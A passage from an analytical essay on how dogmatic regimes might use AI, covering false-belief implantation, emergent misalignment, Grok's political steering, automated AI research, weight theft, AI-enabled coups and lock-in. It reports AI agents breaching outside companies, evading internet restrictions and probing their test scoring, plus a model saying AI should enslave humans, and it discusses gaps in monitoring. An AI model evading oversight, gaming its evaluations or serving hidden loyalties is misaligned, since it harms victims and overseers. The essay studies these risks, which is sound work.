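A model trained in this way might only be repeating the claim. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues therefore tested whether models used the claim in calculations that depended on it indirectly, and whether they still defended it when challenged or asked to look for their own errors. They also tested whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true facts. Plausible false claims often passed these tests. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the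 world were easier to dislodge, and the researchers could distinguish them from true facts using the model's internal activity.

A regime could therefore probably give a model a false account of a massacre more easily than a false theory of heredity like Lysenko's, which conflicts with the rest of the biology the model has read. The regime would have to invent or remove far more text to make the theory convincing, and that would be more likely to damage the model's knowledge of medicine and farming. This is an extrapolation, because the researchers planted individual claims, whereas an ideology is a large set of connected ones.

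Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote programs with security flaws and did not tell the user. They reported that the model then gave harmful or malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for flawed programs for a computer security class.

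The difference suggests that the model had learned something about the kind of character that would secretly give people bad programs. Training a model to deceive users about politics could have a similar effect, but Chinese models do not seem to have become generally malicious. Their training may present the official answers as sincere, and later training may undo some of the harm. Researchers at OpenAI reversed the effect in their own experiments with a few hundred good examples. Betley and colleagues mainly studied changes in the model's values, so their result does not show that dogma would make a model worse at physics.

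### Grok

Elon Musk's American company xAI had trouble controlling the politics of its chatbot Grok in July 2025. It wanted Grok to be less "politically correct", but on 8 July Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed old instructions that it had accidentally reactivated for 16 hours. The instructions were not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The company removed them and apologised.

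The next day xAI released Grok 4, which scored 147.4 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as OpenAI's best model then. Users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, and xAI changed its instructions again. The episode shows that a company can build one of the world's best models while steering the model's politics clumsily. It is weak evidence about dogmatic training, because the problems came at least partly from written instructions, which xAI could change in minutes.

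Musk had proposed something closer to dogmatic training that June, when he said xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then train on the result. It is not publicly known how much of this the company did.

### Whether truth-seeking models win

There is little evidence so far that censorship makes AI models less capable than truth-seeking ones. The best Chinese models are several months behind the frontier, but a shortage of chips explains most or all of the gap, and some heavily censored models are excellent at mathematics.

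However, the tests that CAISI and others use to rank models cover mathematics, science, programming and hacking, which Chinese doctrine barely touches. A model that had absorbed the party's view of Taiwan might be much worse at predicting how Taiwanese voters would react to a blockade. Nobody seems to have published a careful comparison of censored and uncensored models on such predictions. Dogma could do serious harm to a regime's strategy, as it did to Hitler's, even if it does almost none to its engineering.

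The evidence that models learn to compartmentalise is somewhat better. Kimi K2 Thinking gave the party's view much more often in Chinese than in English. It may have learned different accounts from Chinese and English texts, rather than learning the true account and suppressing it in Chinese answers. Either way, the party's doctrine had not replaced the other account throughout the model.

China's rules let research institutes use uncensored models, so the government does not have to rely on the answers the public gets. This avoids much of the danger that a system trained to mislead users will also mislead its owners. But an official who asked an uncensored model about Taiwan would still have to decide whether it was safe to report an unwelcome answer to his superiors.

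## Automated AI research in the hands of a fanatical regime

Dogmatic regimes that built advanced weapons needed specialists they did not fully trust. Stalin's police brought engineers back from labour camps, and Zhou Enlai ordered soldiers to guard China's missile scientists from Mao's supporters. If AI systems could do the specialists' work, a regime might no longer have to tolerate people who think for themselves. Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI scientists and engineers, would reduce its dependence on such people the most, because the regime could then improve its AI without them too.

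The argument has five premises:

1. Dogmatic regimes have needed scientists who could tell them that a theory or a machine was wrong.
2. AI can do those scientists' work.
3. A fanatical regime can obtain such AI and run it.
4. The AI stays good at science while obeying the regime's doctrine.
5. The rulers act on what the AI tells them.

All five premises have to be true. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the argument would have about a 33 per cent chance of being right. Nobody can assign real probabilities to the premises, but some have much better support than others.

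### Whether regimes needed independent scientists

Dogmatic regimes needed scientific skill. Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union needed good physicists and four years of work to build an atomic bomb. But the only freedom its scientists needed was to disagree about technical questions. Andrei Tupolev, for example, designed an excellent bomber while he was a prisoner.

Scientists therefore had some bargaining power but little influence over how the regime governed. Pyotr Kapitsa got a few colleagues out of prison, but the scientists' letter of 1955 did not end Lysenko's influence. Replacing scientists with AI would remove only a weak restraint on a regime's cruelty.

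A fanatical regime's need for skilled people limits what it can do. A physicist takes more than twenty years to educate, so a government that wants physicists has to keep decent schools and universities running. North Korea has to let its hackers see the foreign internet. Automated AI research would largely remove this limit, because a regime that could copy a trained model would need far fewer skilled people.

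### Whether AI can do their work

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic produced the figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings.

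The same month, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's later update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that agents' success rate on tasks of that length rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

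AI agents have done worse in tests of whole research projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to review the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

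The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They also had other AI systems review their drafts. These systems found many of the faults, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have biased them, and two papers are a tiny sample. But an agent using an OpenAI model later failed at one of the questions in nearly all the same ways.

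In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a similar result from October. They asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one devised by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that assesses AI risks, then spent 11 weeks examining data inside Anthropic. Its report of 5 November found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess that AI's help with research caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

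Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models.

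METR's findings are consistent with the failed research projects. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). AI can make good researchers much faster without being able to replace them. The gain in speed is also smaller than it feels to the researchers. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's overall progress had only doubled.

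If AI improved AI research enough, progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when this would happen. In its basic model, more efficient algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI a better researcher. Suppose a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the amount of further improvement per year by 0.5 per cent through the first effect and 0.3 per cent through the second. The total of 0.8 per cent is less than the 1 per cent gain in efficiency, so the rate of growth falls. If the second effect were 0.6 per cent, the total would be 1.1 per cent and growth would speed up.

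They estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. In September, before METR published its report, they roughly estimated that each point had added 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising. Shortages of chips, data or human judgement could also stop an acceleration after it began.

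AISI's *Technical primer* reports that, as of 30 November 2026, people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. AI agents were bad at recognising that an idea had failed and starting again, and dogmatic regimes have had the same weakness. AI does better at clearly defined tasks with a known measure of success, so it should help a regime catch up sooner than it helps one take the lead.

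### Stolen weights, chips and engineers

Any regime can download an open-weight model, but the best models cannot be downloaded. In March 2026 the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3 per cent in a ranking based on users' votes, up from 0.5 per cent in August 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The ranking leaves out models that companies use only internally, and Anthropic had three of these that were better than anything it had released.

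To get those models, a regime would have to steal their weights. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic plans to make its AI harder to steal by the time AI helps it make two years of progress in one year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already reached that threshold. If so, Anthropic may have needed the stronger protection earlier than it expected.

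A regime that stole a model's weights would not get everything the laboratory knows. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, so some valuable knowledge is separate from the model. Libya got very little out of the nuclear technology it bought from A. Q. Khan. But a stolen model might be more useful to unskilled owners than nuclear equipment, because they could ask it for help with the engineering.

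A fanatical regime would also need a lot of computing power to automate AI research. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any given time. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If a thousand researchers used that much daily, it would cost nearly $900 million a year, or about 3 percent of North Korea's annual output. North Korea could pay for this with stolen cryptocurrency, but it would still be short of chips and electricity.

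Automating AI research would make a shortage of researchers less important than a shortage of chips. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. This would suit a regime that has few competent people it trusts. But Tom's Hardware describes another Anthropic scenario, in which AI fully automates its own development and the pace of progress depends almost entirely on the supply of computing power. In that case, North Korea and Iran would lose more from their lack of chips than they gained from needing fewer researchers.

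A stolen model would also become outdated faster. If the leading company makes two years of progress in one, a thief who takes a year to get a stolen model running will start two years behind, measured at the old pace. China could make much better use of stolen weights than North Korea could, since it has excellent engineers, plenty of electricity and many more chips. But its present government is not fanatical in the way Mao's was.

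### Whether the AI would stay able and obedient

Censored Chinese models are good at mathematics and programming, which suggests that an AI can follow a political line and still be good at technical work. Teaching it a false theory of heredity would probably do more damage to its abilities. AISI notes that as AI research is automated, each generation of models shapes the next more. The doctrine might fade if each model trained its successor mainly to be good at engineering, or a false belief might spread to more subjects. Nobody seems to have tested which would happen with a whole ideology.

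Doctrines also change, as the Soviet view of cybernetics did. An AI that sincerely held the earlier view would have had to treat the party's later programme as heresy. A ruler would therefore probably prefer an AI that obeyed him personally. Obedience would be easier to reconcile with accurate science, but the AI would then serve autocracy more than dogma.

### Whether rulers would listen

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could reinforce an autocrat's errors. Democratic governments learn about some of their mistakes from elections and a free press. In an autocracy, people hide their opinions and officials falsify reports, so an AI system learns from distorted data. The ruler then acts on its conclusions, which produces more distorted data. For instance, if the police already think a minority is disloyal,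 they will watch it more closely and find more offences, which the software will count as evidence of disloyalty.

This argument is convincing about political opinions, which frightened people can hide, but less convincing about physical facts. An AI with satellite pictures of China's fields in 1958 could have estimated the harvest without relying on officials' reports.

Mao would still have had to believe the AI's estimate, and he apparently took Peng Dehuai's accurate letter as a challenge to his authority. A ruler might be more willing to believe a machine, since it cannot lead a rival faction, but he can also have it retrained until it gives a more agreeable answer. Technicians who feared his anger would have good reason to retrain it before he saw the original answer.

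Elected leaders dismiss warnings too. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax". But Trump's opinion did not silence the industry. Anthropic published its figures on Claude's share of research less than a week after the essay.

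### Who would notice that an AI was out of control

A regime that ignored bad news might also fail to notice that its AI was escaping supervision. American laboratories had several such incidents in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then shut down part of its training system and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. METR published an independent investigation in August.

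On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Openness did not prevent any of these breaches, and in one case the victim reported the attack before the developer knew its agents were responsible. In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its controls, another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

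Openness did help outsiders find out what had happened and challenge the companies' accounts. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes an example that did not involve hacking. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report added that a speed-up above that factor seemed plausible. The public learned of the difference because METR had read the private version and was free to publish its own conclusions.

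A fanatical regime would lack most of these sources of information. Foreign victims could still report an attack, much as foreign analysts helped expose the flaw in Chernobyl's control rods. But if an AI misbehaved only inside the regime's laboratories, outsiders would probably not find out, and the rulers might not either.

On the other hand, rulers obsessed with loyalty might be more cautious with AI. Beria distrusted his physicists and had them watched, and someone like him might refuse to give an AI control of anything important. A police state could also supervise AI more closely. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week, but people review only around 50 of the most serious. A secret police force could assign thousands of officers to read the rest.

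However, the officers would have to understand what they were reading, and the security captains who ran Soviet prison bureaus often did not. The officers might also look for the wrong signs. METR's investigators found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored, and an AI could behave that way even if it passed every examination in the party's doctrine.

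Suspicious rulers also tend to have frightened subordinates. A technician who reported that the leader's AI was evading supervision would be admitting his own department's failure and probably causing an expensive delay. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power allocated to training them fell by 59 per cent in a week, although most of the freed capacity went to other models. Few managers working to a dictator's deadline would volunteer for a similar disruption. An obsession with loyalty would probably delay a regime's use of AI, but it would also make problems harder to find once the AI was in use.

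### Coups, lock-in and timing

The harm from dogma builds up slowly. If dogma makes a regime's progress 10 per cent slower, the regime falls six months behind in five years and five years behind in fifty. A successful theft or a larger budget could close a six-month gap.

A short lead could matter much more if AI took over AI research. In his 2023 talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson suggested that AI software might then progress, for example, ten times as fast, though he said bottlenecks might prevent this. At that speed, a developer that automated its research six months before its rival would make as much progress in those six months as it would have made in five years at the earlier pace. If that gave it enough military or economic power to stop others from catching up, its ideology's long-run effect on science would hardly matter.

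Automated AI research favours whoever is already ahead rather than fanatics in general, and no fanatical government is close to the frontier in AI. A fanatical group would have a better chance if it took over a country near the frontier.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines how AI could help a small group take power. Plotters have always needed many people to obey them. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed partly because special forces refused to storm the parliament. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might not refuse. The researchers worry that leaders could make such systems loyal to them personally, that someone could build in secret loyalties, or that a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. They recommend training AI to refuse to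 help with coups, checking it for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems.

A successful coup in a leading country would give the plotters its chips, power stations and laboratories, which they could not get by stealing model weights. But an ambitious politician or company director with no ideology could also use AI to stage a coup. Fanaticism would matter more to what the new rulers did with their power than to whether they could seize it.

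*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI as capable as people could let an institution pursue fixed goals for millions of years or more. Human institutions change because their leaders die, their successors disagree and their subjects rebel. AI systems could store a detailed description of the founders' goals, compare copies to correct errors, and enforce those goals without human police. This would work only if no outside rival could overthrow the institution.

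Past scientific doctrines, including those enforced under Khrushchev and Mao, ended in large part because leaders died or were removed. A locked-in regime would have no such changes of leadership, and with no rival it could survive while holding false beliefs about biology.

But lock-in also requires AI that reliably does what its owners intend. A regime whose engineers are afraid to report misbehavior would be less likely to build it, and might give lasting power to an AI whose goals differ from the regime's.
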